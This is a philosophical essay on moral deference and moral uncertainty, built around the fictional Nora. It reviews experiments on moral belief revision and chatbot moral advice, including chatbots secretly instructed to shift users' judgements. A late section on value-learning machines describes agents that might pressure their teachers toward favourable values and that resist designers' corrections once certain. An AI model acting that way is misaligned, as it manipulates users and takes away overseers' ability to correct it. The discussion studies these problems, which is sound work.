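If Nora has always wanted to care about whatever is worth caring about, the magistrate's word is as useful to her as Gillian's e-reader. She also has Sliwa's first reason for trusting him, since people are likely to be biased about their own families. But if family honour is one of her final values, he has told her that it isn't worth serving, rather than how to serve it, and she may believe him and still care about it.

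### Believing it without feeling it

Fletcher thinks most explanations of the puzzle overlook how psychologically peculiar moral deference is. If someone asks where the stadium is, "It's on 21st Street. Ruth told me" is a good answer, and there's nothing funny about taking Ruth's word that the Spanish word "soñoliento" means sleepy. But "It's wrong to watch boxing. Ruth told me" sounds like a joke, and so does "This painting is beautiful. Ruth told me."

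He suggests that moral and aesthetic judgements are closely connected to feelings and other desire-like attitudes, and that people can't easily form such attitudes on someone's say-so. One reason is that these attitudes respond to particular features of their objects. If a trustworthy friend tells you only that Colin is admirable, you may believe it, and perhaps even know it, but you won't admire him until you hear what he has done. Another reason is that people take their present feelings to be warranted unless they learn something that undermines them. Even then, the feelings may persist, as when someone feels guilty although she knows she did nothing wrong. If a food disgusts you, an expert's assurance that it is delicious probably won't change that.

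Someone who changes her mind about the death penalty only because she trusts an adviser has learned nothing new about it. So she has nothing new to be angry about, and her old feelings will probably continue.

Metaethical theories explain the oddity in different ways. If moral judgements are sentiments, as some expressivists think, Eleanor can't really judge that eating meat is wrong just because her friend says so, or can do so only with difficulty. If a moral judgement is a belief combined with a sentiment, she can easily get the belief from her friend, but not the sentiment.

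On Fletcher's version for realists, to judge an act wrong is to believe that a sentiment such as resentment would be *fitting*, and facts about what is fitting don't depend on anyone's sentiments. Eleanor can then take the whole judgement from her friend and even know that it's true. But her friend's word can't easily give her the resentment she now believes is fitting, so she lacks an attitude she thinks she ought to have. A realist of this kind can therefore accept McGrath's moral facts and moral experts and still expect moral deference to seem odd.

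Some realists can't use this explanation because they don't think moral judgements are about sentiments. Fletcher counts Railton among them. But if these realists are also externalists about motivation, they already expect that people can learn moral facts without caring about them. They may find it harder to explain why learning those facts from someone else seems so odd.

Fileva objects that moral judgements often seem acceptable without any feeling. People can read about a disaster in a distant country and conclude, for good reasons, that it is terrible, without being upset. Nobody thinks they formed that judgement in the wrong way. This is good reason to doubt that missing feelings explain what is *inappropriate* about deference. But it doesn't refute Fletcher's claim that testimony normally fails to bring the feelings with it, which is the part of his view that matters for the correction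 argument.

Hills is surely right that people who are told they should help the needy are sometimes moved to do it, but someone who wants to do whatever is right will be moved by any moral belief she accepts, wherever she got it. The father who turned in his murderous son was moved in this way, though he still loved him. If Nora has the same general desire, she may go home from the magistrate's garden and stop answering insults. She will probably still mind them, because they are connected with her grandmother in tears over the shopkeeper and the look on her uncle's face when people laugh, and the magistrate hasn't told her anything about those.

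Nora's credence that honour matters fell from 80% to 17% as soon as the magistrate spoke, but her concern for honour hardly changed. This could happen even if moral realism is true, the magistrate knows the moral facts, and she is right to believe him. Unless Nora is being irrational, her case counts against the correction argument's fourth premise, that a rational agent's final values change to match its beliefs about value.

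A defender could say that she is. Fletcher allows that a clash between a person's moral beliefs and her sentiments may be irrational, though he also suggests it may only be a kind of discord. Internalists would add that her new judgement must motivate her to some extent if she is rational, but it could do that without removing the old concern. It also isn't obvious that reason requires her to drop a concern when she has learned nothing new about what she cares about. If an expert convinces someone that a song she loves is badly written, she may go on loving it, and we wouldn't normally call her irrational.

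Some people's values do follow what others tell them, but they aren't a very encouraging example. A devoted sect member may stop caring about her family as soon as the sect's leader says that families don't matter. If Nora were like that, her final values would be only as safe as her judgement about whom to trust, so she would have good reason to be careful about whom she listened to.

The magistrate can still help Nora decide about the year of reading. She was unsure whether losing her concern for family honour would be a correction or damage. After hearing him, she is 83% confident that honour doesn't matter, so she has more reason to think that the reading would correct her if it persuaded her of this. From the books and the company, she might also learn what the feuds had done to people and what life was like without them, and this might change her feelings in a way his verdict alone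 could not. So she could trust him about what her values should be and use the year to acquire them. But his word gives her a reason to do this only if she already cares whether the things she values are worth valuing. If she doesn't, he could tell her that she should, but she might believe him and still not care.

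## Experiments on moral belief revision and moral advice, from 2015

Psychologists and philosophers have run experiments on whether people's moral views respond to cases, arguments and advice. Most measured only what people said they believed. Two classroom studies also tracked behaviour, but none of the experiments directly measured what people cared about for its own sake.

### One case against a principle

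Most people agree that in life-or-death situations one should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives", but most also think it would be wrong to kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, tested whether thinking about the organ case would make people less confident in the principle.

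They recruited 195 people online and had them judge six short stories. The last story was the organ case for one group and had no moral content for the other. Everyone then marked their agreement with the principle on a sliding scale without numbers, which made it hard to remember an answer and repeat it later. About six hours afterwards, 67 of them rated the principle again. Among these 67, those who had read the organ case agreed with the principle less than the others did, by about 0.8 standard deviations at first and 0.6 after the delay. Psychologists would call these differences medium to large.

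In a second experiment, some participants didn't rate the principle until the later session. Those who had read the organ case still agreed less with the principle, so people seem to have changed their minds without being prompted. About two-thirds of the participants in each experiment didn't return for the later session, although their first ratings hadn't differed reliably from those of the people who did.

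Unlike someone who turns over ten cards, these participants got no new information about the world. They apparently noticed that two of their opinions conflicted and partly gave up one of them. An ideal Bayesian would have noticed the conflict from the start, so conditionalization doesn't describe what they did. Consistency didn't determine which opinion they should give up, since they could also have resolved the conflict by deciding that killing the patient was right.

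Horne and colleagues also admit that some people may not have thought of killing when they read "whatever means necessary". If so, they learned from the organ case what the sentence implied, and their moral views may not have changed much.

### Arguments about meat

Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* describes a voter who changed both his opinion and his vote after talking to a friend. *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) looked for changes in both opinion and behavior among 1,143 philosophy students at the University of California, Riverside. Some read an article by James Rachels, who argues that enjoying the taste of meat doesn't justify the suffering of animals on factory farms. They discussed it in class for 50 minutes and could watch a film at home. The rest did the same with material on giving to charity.

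About a week later, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus food receipts for 495 of the students, and focused on purchases of at least $4.99 to leave out small snacks and drinks. The share of these purchases that contained meat fell from 52% before the class to 45% after it in the meat group, and stayed at 52% in the charity group. The fall seems to have lasted at least several weeks, and to have come from many students eating slightly less meat, since only one clearly switched to vegetarian food.

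Schwitzgebel had predicted the class would make no detectable difference to what students bought. In his earlier research, philosophy professors were much more likely than other professors to say eating meat is morally bad, but reported eating it about as often. His prediction did hold for the $10 campus restaurant vouchers that the researchers gave students. In each group, only 10% of the vouchers used went on vegetarian or vegan food.

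According to the correction argument's fourth premise, students who came to think that eating meat was wrong should have become less inclined to eat it. But the correlation between students' opinions and the share of their later purchases that contained meat was only −0.13, where 0 would mean no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. The correlation may be weak partly because the researchers had, on average, fewer than six of the larger receipts per student after the class, which is a small sample of someone's diet.

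*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment by the same researchers, with 730 students. About half of them watched a film that included factory-farm footage. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, with no detectable difference between students who saw the film and those who didn't. The receipts, from 113 of the students, suggest that the film may have affected behaviour more than opinion. Meat's share of all purchases fell from 30% to 21% among students who saw it and from 30% to 25% among those who didn't, while it hardly changed among 226 students from outside the classes.

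With so few students, the difference between 21% and 25% could easily be chance. If the difference is real, the footage changed what people ate without changing what they said they believed. That would fit Fletcher's suggestion that feelings respond more to particular features of a thing than to a verdict about it. The students' opinions were somewhat related to their purchases. Among those who agreed after the class that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, 35% of the larger purchases contained meat, compared with 50% among those who didn't.

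It is also unclear how much of the effect came from reasons. Just before the end of each class, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours, and 39% did. But the proportion ranged from 5% in one class to 79% in another, and in one of them a student had stood up and announced that they would pledge. Some students may have followed their classmates, and the correction argument doesn't cover changes that come from wanting to fit in. The teachers' own diets probably mattered less, since meat purchases fell about as much among students whose teachers weren't vegetarian.

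These studies are good evidence that a moral argument can change what people do, but they don't show that anyone's final values changed. Most of the students presumably disliked animal suffering already, and Rachels told them how much of it their lunches involved. They may have learned a new fact and kept the same aim, like the woman Strandberg describes, who started giving to beggars. To test the preservation argument, researchers would need students who hadn't cared about animals and came to care because of the article.

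### What people think of moral testimony

Andow (2019), in *Why don't we trust moral testimony?*, tested whether other people share philosophers' intuition that something is wrong with moral deference. He asked each of 301 people online to imagine learning either that a painting was large, that a painting was beautiful, or that an action was immoral. They rated how legitimate it would be to rely solely on a friend's word, and whether they would then *know* it. They also answered the same questions about relying on firsthand experience. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from −100 to 100.

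| | Legitimate, from a friend | Legitimate, firsthand | Knowledge, from a friend | Knowledge, firsthand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The painting is large | −1 | 47 | 47 | 46 |
| The action is immoral | −32 | 31 | −22 | 37 |
| The painting is beautiful | −48 | 56 | −38 | 53 |

Participants thought they could know a painting's size from a friend as well as from seeing it, but they doubted that a friend's word could give them moral knowledge. This is awkward for Hills, who thinks testimony can give people moral knowledge but usually not moral understanding. However, as Andow points out, participants may not have distinguished the two.

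People who thought moral disagreement was common, or that people often mislead others about morality, tended to consider it less legitimate to rely on a friend. Each of these beliefs statistically accounted for about 35% of the gap in legitimacy between the moral question and the question about size, though the two shares may overlap. Neither explained the gap in knowledge.

Andow found no sign that people distrust moral testimony because they doubt there are moral facts. Most participants thought there was a fact about whether it's okay to hit people just because you feel like it, but very few people would doubt that, whatever they think about harder moral questions.

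The participants knew nothing about how reliable the imaginary friend was, whereas Nora has decades of evidence about the magistrate. They were also only giving their opinion of moral testimony, and people may disapprove of relying on someone's word but still be influenced by it.

### Advice from chatbots

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) measured how the chatbot's advice affected people's moral judgments. In December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the researchers asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers favoured the sacrifice and others opposed it. The researchers then showed each participant one of these answers, followed by a version of the trolley problem.

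In one version, the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge. Most participants who had read an answer in favour of the sacrifice approved of pushing him, and most who had read one against it disapproved. Telling people that the answer came from a chatbot rather than a human moral adviser made little difference.

Afterwards, 80% said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. But when the researchers worked out what judgements participants thought they would have made on their own, these still differed depending on which advice they had read. So participants underestimated how much the advice had influenced them.

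The analysis included only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could correctly say who had advised them and what the advice was. The advice may have had less effect on the others, who were probably paying less attention. The chatbot's answers contained arguments, which the researchers describe as well phrased but not very deep, so the experiment doesn't separate deference from persuasion. It also didn't measure whether the effect lasted. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, found in two studies with 1,925 participants that ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions much as an expert's did. Some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions, were harder to shift, as Fletcher's account of feelings might suggest.

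Other researchers have asked how good the advice seems. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations without knowing who or what had written them. The participants rated evaluations from OpenAI's language model GPT-4 more highly than those from undergraduates. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes this result to the model's style.

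In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared a later model, GPT-4o, with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They considered the model's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

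People may still prefer not to consult a model. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, gave 642 people dilemmas from the same column. Before seeing any advice, one group said they would prefer an AI's to a human expert's in only 27% of cases. A second group read advice from both GPT-4 and Appiah, labeled by source, and found the AI's more useful in 47% of cases. Without the labels, the figure was 54%.

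The first group answered a slightly different question from the other two, so the rise from 27% to 47% may not come entirely from seeing the advice. The difference between 47% and 54% is easier to interpret, because those groups read the same advice and only the labels differed. Some people evidently thought less of advice because it came from a machine. But participants were all judging advice on other people's problems, and the researchers didn't measure whether the advice changed anyone's moral views.

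### Lasting changes in both directions

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, measured whether talking to a chatbot changed people's moral judgments, and checked again two weeks later. Their 53 participants rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants then discussed eight of the cases with chatbots. In four conversations, the researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to push the participant's rating down if it was above five and up if it was below. In the other four, a different chatbot kept to non-moral topics.

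When the chatbot pushed for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 just after the conversation and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it pushed for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, though only 26 of the people who returned had such a conversation. Ratings hardly changed after the neutral conversations. Participants found the two chatbots about equally convincing, which suggests they didn't notice the attempt to persuade them.

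The chatbot pushed extreme ratings towards the middle, where they tend to drift anyway when people answer a second time. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation for the change. The chatbot had a small and inconsistent effect on how severely participants wanted to punish wrongdoers. People it had persuaded to judge an act less harshly didn't want significantly less punishment for it. So even a lasting change in someone's moral judgement may have little effect on closely related attitudes.

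The experiment also shows that a change of moral view can last without being a correction, unless the chatbot happened to push people towards the truth in both directions. The problem is clearer in the bridge case, where people received opposite advice about the same act. If there is a right answer, one piece of advice led people away from it, but the results don't show which. The researchers could have checked a map if the question had been where Tartu is, but nobody has an independent measure of moral truth. Experiments can therefore show that moral views respond to reasons and testimony, but not that the response is a correction.

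Agreement among experts is the closest thing to an independent check on whether a moral belief is true. Schwitzgebel and his co-authors chose to study meat partly because most philosophers who write about it think that typical North Americans would do better to eat less factory-farmed meat. A realist may take this agreement as evidence about the moral facts, but it consists of more moral opinions, and someone who thinks those philosophers are wrong could say that the class had misled its students.

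Researchers could test how people regard a change in their values before it happens by telling them which way a conversation was likely to move their moral views and asking whether they still wanted to have it. Nora faces that choice about her year of reading, but none of these experiments offered it to participants.

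## Uncertainty about what is right, and agents that expect to learn it

Someone who thinks her moral views may be wrong might agree to a conversation that could change them, because she wants to find out. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty model such a person formally. In their model, she has one fixed aim, to do what is right, and treats her other values as estimates of what is right.

Moral uncertainty means dividing one's credence among rival moral views, as one might among rival factual hypotheses. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the example of Alice, who can spend £20 on a meal out or on bed nets that protect children from malaria. She may know exactly what the nets would do and still not know whether she is obliged to buy them. Catholic theologians discussed similar problems from the sixteenth century on, but the modern debate mostly dates from around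 2000, when Ted Lockhart published *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*.

### Acting before the question is settled

MacAskill and colleagues describe a "morally conscientious" agent, who tries her best to find out what is right, prefers doing right to doing wrong, and minds serious wrongs more than minor ones. On each moral view she takes seriously, her options have some degree of choiceworthiness, which is the strength of the reasons for choosing them. She should maximise *expected* choiceworthiness, the average over those views weighted by her credence in each:

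EC(A) = Σᵢ C(Tᵢ) × CWᵢ(A)

Here C(Tᵢ) is her credence in the moral view Tᵢ, and CWᵢ(A) is how choiceworthy act A is on that view.

Suppose one of Nora's cousins has married into the neighbours' family, and the older relatives want everyone to stop speaking to the cousin. Nora can join in (act A) or stay on friendly terms (act B). She is 80% confident that family honour matters for its own sake, in which case joining in is worth 10. If honour is worthless, joining in is needlessly cruel and worth −20. Staying friendly is worth 6 either way.

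| | Honour matters (0.8) | Honour is worthless (0.2) | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: shun the cousin | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| B: stay friendly | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Settle the question, then choose | 10 | 6 | 9.2 |

If Nora has to choose now, she should stay friendly, even though she thinks shunning her cousin is probably the better act. Lockhart considered telling people to do whatever is most likely to be right, but rejected that rule.

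A case from *Moral Uncertainty* shows what is wrong with always doing what is most likely to be right. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human and a chimpanzee. Giving it all to the human would produce 50 units of welfare, giving it all to the chimpanzee would produce 100, and splitting it would produce 49 for each. Susan is sure that total welfare is what counts, but thinks the chimpanzee's welfare is equally likely to count fully or not at all. Splitting the drug has an expected worth of 73.5, compared with 50 for each of the other options. Yet splitting is slightly wrong on both views, so someone who followed the rule would never do it.

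These sums assume that we can compare worth across moral views. The 10 and the −20 in Nora's table belong to different views, and neither view determines how its units compare with the other's. Suppose we divide the second column by ten. Staying friendly is still better than shunning on that view, and by the same proportion. But the expected worth of shunning rises to 7.6 and that of staying friendly falls to 4.92, so Nora should now shun her cousin.

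MacAskill and colleagues think that such comparisons often make sense, but their own example shows how ambiguous they can be. Someone who comes to think that animals matter as much as people could mean that animals matter far more than she had supposed, or that people matter far less. They treat these as two moral views and ask her to divide her credence between them. If no comparison is possible, they recommend adjusting the scales so that each view's scores are equally spread out. The scores can then be combined, but Nora's decision about her cousin may depend on the adjustment.

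### The value of finding out

If Nora could find out whether honour matters before choosing, her expected value would rise from 6 to 9.2, so finding out is worth 3.2 to her. This applies Good's theorem about free evidence to moral views instead of factual possibilities.

As with the parish records, inconclusive evidence can help, but only if it might change her choice. A year of reading that would lead her to the truth 90% of the time, whichever view is true, is worth 2.36. At 60%, the reading would not change her choice, so it is worth nothing for this decision.

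Learning what is right can be worth a lot of money. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a foundation with $10 million to spend on either malaria nets or campaigns to free hens from cages. Its leader is 99% confident that better conditions for hens have no moral value, but if they do have value, the campaigns would do 38 times as much good as the nets. She should be willing to pay up to $3.7 million to learn the truth before choosing. Studying the philosophical arguments is worth $2.3 million if she thinks the weight of argument is right about such things 90% of the time, but nothing if she thinks it is right 70% of the time.

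Nora's reason for welcoming moral information depends on what her numbers stand for. Suppose her friend Vera is in the same position but has no moral doubts. Vera cares about honour but cares more about her cousin, so shunning is worth 4 to her and staying friendly is worth 6. If they have to choose today, Vera and Nora will do the same thing.

Then someone offers each of them the inquiry. It has an 80% chance of making Vera shun her cousin and a 20% chance of leaving her friendly. By her present values, the inquiry is worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 4.4, less than the 6 she gets by declining. So Vera has a reason to refuse, in line with the preservation argument, whereas Nora can expect to gain 3.2. Vera's numbers are her final values, while Nora's are estimates of something else, and Nora judges the result by the same standard before and after the inquiry.

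This differs from the old way of reconciling the two arguments, in which Nora has only one final value and never loses it. MacAskill and colleagues, like many of Smith's critics, think that a good person also cares directly about particular things, and that coming to see an act as wrong should change those concerns. So family honour could be one of Nora's final values, and she could lose it.

The loss of her concern for honour will count against the inquiry unless she cares about honour only on the supposition that it matters. If she also wants the family's standing protected even if it is worthless, she is partly like Vera, and that wish gives her a reason to stay at home. It is doubtful that people's deepest concerns are usually conditional in this way, since few parents love their children only on the supposition that their children are worth loving.

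### Should the odds of a moral view matter?

Some philosophers reject the model at an earlier point, because they don't think a person's credences in moral views should affect what she does. In *Running Risks Morally*, Weatherson (2014) compares two women. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and is fairly sure, but not certain, that an unmarked bottle contains syrup rather than arsenic. Martha is fairly sure, but not certain, that eating steak is permissible, and she happens to be right. Carla would do wrong to use the bottle, but Weatherson thinks Martha does nothing wrong in ordering the steak, even though tofu would certainly be permissible.

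In his 2019 book *Normative Externalism*, he defends the view that the most important standards for judging actions don't depend on what the agent believes about those standards. He also thinks Martha could only have a bad motive for choosing the tofu. By hypothesis, she has no duty to value the cow's interests above her dinner, so her motive would have to be avoiding wrongness as such, which Michael Smith called a fetish.

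Weatherson supports this with a case about self-interest. Bruce could visit an art gallery or play video games with friends, and he would enjoy the games more. He gives a little credence to the theory that higher pleasures contribute more to a person's welfare, but the theory is false. Weatherson thinks it would be perverse of Bruce to go to the gallery just in case the theory is true.

MacAskill and colleagues answer with the example of Charlie, who is fairly confident that only pleasure makes a life go well. Someone offers him a slightly more pleasant life inside a machine, where his friendships and achievements would be illusions. Plugging in seems too risky, even if he is right about pleasure. Charlie's case is more convincing than Bruce's, perhaps because Bruce risks only an evening. In *Moral uncertainty and fetishistic motivation*, Sepielli (2016) denies both that acting on moral uncertainty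 requires caring about rightness as such and that caring about it would be bad. He adds that whether someone should take moral uncertainty into account doesn't depend on the quality of her motive in the way Weatherson's argument requires.

A better test of Weatherson's view is whether it can explain why anyone should investigate a moral question. In a variation on the vial case, Susan can pay $5 for a letter from her future self explaining what she concluded after thinking for a long time about chimpanzees. It seems obvious that Susan should buy it. But whichever moral view is true, the best option is to give the whole vial to the right patient and keep the $5. So if Susan ought simply to do what is in fact best, she ought not to buy the letter. Nora's year of reading is like buying the letter, but slower and more expensive.

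Weatherson agrees that moral reflection is a good practice, but he explains it differently. He thinks people reflect to organise the values they already have and to reconcile them when they conflict. Nora might read because her concern for honour clashes with her affection for her cousin. A lot of moral thinking probably starts this way. But this explanation gives her no reason to question a value that fits with everything else she cares about, even though that value could be mistaken.

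Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, objects on the grounds of blame:

1. If people should act on their moral credences, someone who is certain of a false moral view should do what that view requires.
2. People who act as they should, given everything they believe, are not to blame for what they do.
3. But Max, who works for the Mafia and is sincerely convinced that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people, is to blame for killing them.
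4. So it is false that people should act on their moral credences.

Another of Harman's cases has the same structure as Nora's table. Bob taught his son to drive and has promised to teach his daughter Sue. After listening to some speeches, he is 10% confident that teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong. If that wrong would be grave enough, keeping his promise has lower expected choiceworthiness than breaking it. Harman thinks he plainly should teach her anyway, and that Sue could reasonably resent him if he didn't.

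MacAskill and colleagues reply that certainty alone is no excuse. They don't blame Susan for splitting the drug because, unlike someone who acts on blind faith, she did her best to find out what was right. But Harman had already argued that Max might have thought about morality as much as most people do, listened to the arguments against him, and still got it wrong, because ethics is hard.

Sepielli (2017), in *How moral uncertaintism can be both true and interesting*, defends the more modest claim that a rule for moral uncertainty can specify what would count as someone's best try at doing what she has objective reason to do. On this view, Bob's best try can still be a bad one. This is enough for the correction argument, which concerns what a rational agent would do, not whom to blame. But Bob's case also shows how little the model guarantees, because if speeches can raise his credence in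 a repellent view, the same calculation that protects Nora's cousin can also deprive Sue of her driving lessons.

Hedden (2016), in *Does mite make right?*, thinks the search for such a rule is bound to fail. One of his reasons is that moral facts, unlike many ordinary facts, are always accessible in principle. Even if he is right, Nora doesn't yet know the relevant ones, and she has to decide what to do about her cousin.

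### Doubt that goes all the way up

Nora treats her view of honour as fallible, but she may also be wrong about how to weigh moral views against one another. Weatherson illustrates this with an agent who has credences in three moral views, X, Y and Z. In the table, an act is permissible on a view if it scores zero or more.

| | X (0.5) | Y (0.1) | Z (0.4) | Chance of being permissible | Expected worth |
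|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act P | 0 | 0 | −20 | 0.6 | −8 |
| Act Q | 0 | −30 | −10 | 0.5 | −7 |
| Act R | −1 | −5 | 0 | 0.4 | −1 |

(Weatherson gives the last figure as −2, a slip that doesn't affect the ranking.) If she should do whatever is most likely to be permissible, P is best and R is worst, but the ranking reverses if she should maximise expected worth. She can't decide between these rules, so she avoids whatever either ranks last and chooses Q. But she might doubt that compromise too, and then doubt her way of handling that doubt.

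MacAskill and colleagues don't think this regress is a real threat. People can be uncertain at any given level, but it doesn't follow that they can be uncertain at every level at once. Most people would struggle to understand a fourth-level doubt. So an agent can go up to the first level at which she has no doubts and follow the rule there. They admit that this instruction applies even to people who reject it, but so does any other instruction, including "deal with moral uncertainty in whatever way you see fit".

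Weatherson, by contrast, thinks that if every theory must impose some standard that an agent might sincerely reject, a standard about what is valuable is better than a technical one about uncertainty. Either way, the agent in the model always relies on something she isn't currently treating as fallible, and the preservation argument applies to that.

Suppose a persuasive friend wants Nora to stop averaging and always act on the view she finds most likely. If persuaded, she would shun her cousin, which has an expected worth of 4 instead of 6 by the rule she uses now, so she has a reason to avoid the friend. She could instead give some credence to the friend's rule, but she would then need a further rule for weighing the two, and someone could try to talk her out of that one.

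Her fixed aim is even harder to correct. She would refuse a drug that made her indifferent to right and wrong, since she would do less of what is right afterwards. Arguments can't change the aim either, as long as she follows her rule. Suppose she reads a strong argument that no act is better than any other. On that view all her options score the same, so it can't change which of them has the highest expected worth. Even if she became 99% confident of it, she would go on acting on the remaining 1%. She might give up the aim if she decided that people do more good when they don't think about rightness, but she would do so to serve that aim.

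Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, offers a way to do without the fixed desire. He derives the requirements of practical rationality from an agent's beliefs about what is valuable regardless of anyone's desires. If he is right, someone who cares only about family honour, but thinks there is a 20% chance that it is worthless, would be irrational to ignore that possibility. This would help the correction argument a great deal, because if Vera had any such doubts, she could no longer rationally refuse the inquiry just because she had no wish to be right. But his view makes responding to beliefs about value a requirement of reason, which followers of Hume deny. It also leaves the agent with a rule for weighing moral views.

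Nora also needs a standard of moral evidence. The year of reading was worth 2.36 or nothing depending on how reliable she thought it was, and she has to estimate that by her present standards. By those standards, learning to treat a sect leader's word as 99% reliable would lead her to choose badly, so she resists it, but someone with terrible standards would reason in the same way.

Harman describes Mary, who believes that a bad way of reasoning is a good one. Harman says Mary still shouldn't believe the conclusions it leads to. But if we offered Mary a course in better reasoning, she might well expect it to damage her mind.

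The most promising reply is that Mary needn't replace her standards all at once. She can use her memory and her grasp of simple examples to test one habit of reasoning, then later use the improved habit to test something else. She has to keep some standards fixed at each step, but none has to stay fixed for ever. Similarly, MacAskill and colleagues suggest estimating the value of moral inquiry partly from how often past study has changed one's views.

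That makes the agent coherent, but it doesn't ensure that she reaches the truth. Two people who revise the same standards in a different order may end up with different standards, as the two versions of Nora who read the Stoics and the anthropologists did. And at each step, the agent has to judge the next change by whatever she hasn't yet questioned.

### Machines that learn what to value

Daniel Dewey proposed an artificial agent with this structure in 2011. The easiest way for a machine to earn rewards for making people happy might be to alter their minds so that anything made them happy. LessWrong Wiki's *Value learning* quotes his alternative, to give the agent "a pool of possible utility functions" (rival ways of assigning utilities to outcomes) and a probability for each, based on its interactions so far. The agent chooses the act with the highest average utility across the pool, weighted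 by these probabilities, as Nora does across moral views. It revises the probabilities as it observes more.

Such an agent needs to learn what is valuable without influencing the answer. On Nora's figures, the best available act is worth 10 if honour matters and 6 if it doesn't. An agent that scored its future by whatever values it ended up learning would therefore prefer to learn that honour matters, and might pressure its teachers to say so. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong 2015) sets out when this kind of problem arises and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. Nora has no such incentive, because an answer she got by pressuring her teachers would not be evidence about whether honour matters.

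An agent that is open to correction only because it is uncertain becomes less open as it learns. Settling whether honour matters was worth 3.2 at 80% confidence that it does, but is worth only 0.26 at 99% and nothing at 100%. If its designers try to change its values once it is certain, the agent expects to learn nothing and to act worse afterwards, so it has the same reason to resist as Vera. It would have that reason even if it had misread the evidence and become certain of the wrong thing.

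## How anti-realists explain moral error, from 2006

Nora's estimates of what honour is worth can be accurate or inaccurate only if they are estimates of something. Realists say they are estimates of moral facts. Sharon Street argues that if there were such facts, people would have little reason to trust their opinions about them. Anti-realists like her explain moral error in other ways, and they disagree about which changes in a person's values are corrections.

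### Street's Darwinian dilemma

*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) begins with the claim that natural selection has enormously influenced what people value. Almost everyone thinks that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they have reason to shun or punish someone who has deliberately harmed them. Creatures with the opposite tendencies would have left few descendants. If humans had evolved to be more like lions, men might often feel they had reason to kill another man's children, and women might not hold it against them.

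Street thinks our ancestors inherited simpler tendencies, such as a pull towards feeding their young or returning favours, rather than moral judgements. In her view, chimpanzees seem to have similar tendencies. People can reflect on these tendencies and reject them, but if the tendencies had been very different, people's considered judgements would have been very different too. Nora's concern for her family's standing looks like a product of this history, since it makes her help her relatives and punish anyone who slights them.

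Street asks realists whether this influence had anything to do with the moral facts. If they say it didn't, she replies that people's values are like a boat that sets out for Bermuda but goes wherever the wind and tides push it. The boat might reach Bermuda by luck, but nobody should expect it to, and most of our values would likewise probably be wrong.

A realist might reply that people can correct for natural selection's influence by reflecting on their values and changing them. Street answers that they can only assess some values by relying on others. If natural selection distorted the values they started with, it also distorted the ones they use to check the rest, so proposed corrections are as doubtful as present values. Nora's friends may argue that her neighbours' feelings matter as much as her family's, but that argument relies on a concern for others that natural selection also helped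 to shape.

The realist can instead say that natural selection favoured people who could recognise moral truths. Street thinks this is poor science. A reflex makes people pull their hands away from hot surfaces, and judging that they should return favours makes them do so. Both responses helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, and we can explain this without supposing that the judgement was true.

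Street says the problem extends beyond evolution to any influence that explains a large enough share of our values without reference to moral facts. Nora's memory of her grandmother crying over the shopkeeper can't explain everything she values, but it might explain much of her concern for honour, and we can give that explanation without saying whether honour matters.

### A realist reply

Skarsaune argues in *Darwin and Moral Realism* that evolution could have led people towards moral truths without favouring anyone for recognising them. Natural selection made people enjoy food, sex and their children's welfare, because those who enjoyed these things pursued them harder and left more offspring. It also led them to judge these things good. If pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it and pain is usually bad, those judgements are mostly true, because they are about things that people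 enjoy.

Skarsaune accepts that if pleasure isn't usually good, many or most of our beliefs about value are probably false. But he thinks realists would have to accept that anyway. Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, also explains the match between moral beliefs and moral facts as a "pre-established harmony". Skarsaune says Enoch's version assumes that survival is good.

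Street had already argued that realists can't rely on pain. She imagines a patient who takes a drug and starts to enjoy the sensation from his broken leg. If pain is just that sensation, it's no longer clear that he has any reason to stop it. If pain is a sensation the sufferer feels as something to be rid of, its badness depends partly on the sufferer's attitude. It then can't support realism, which Street defines as the view that some truths about value don't depend on any of our attitudes. Skarsaune replies that realists such as Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit claim only that these truths are independent of people's beliefs and judgements, not of their feelings. That weaker independence is enough for the correction argument, because it still allows Nora's judgement about honour to be false.

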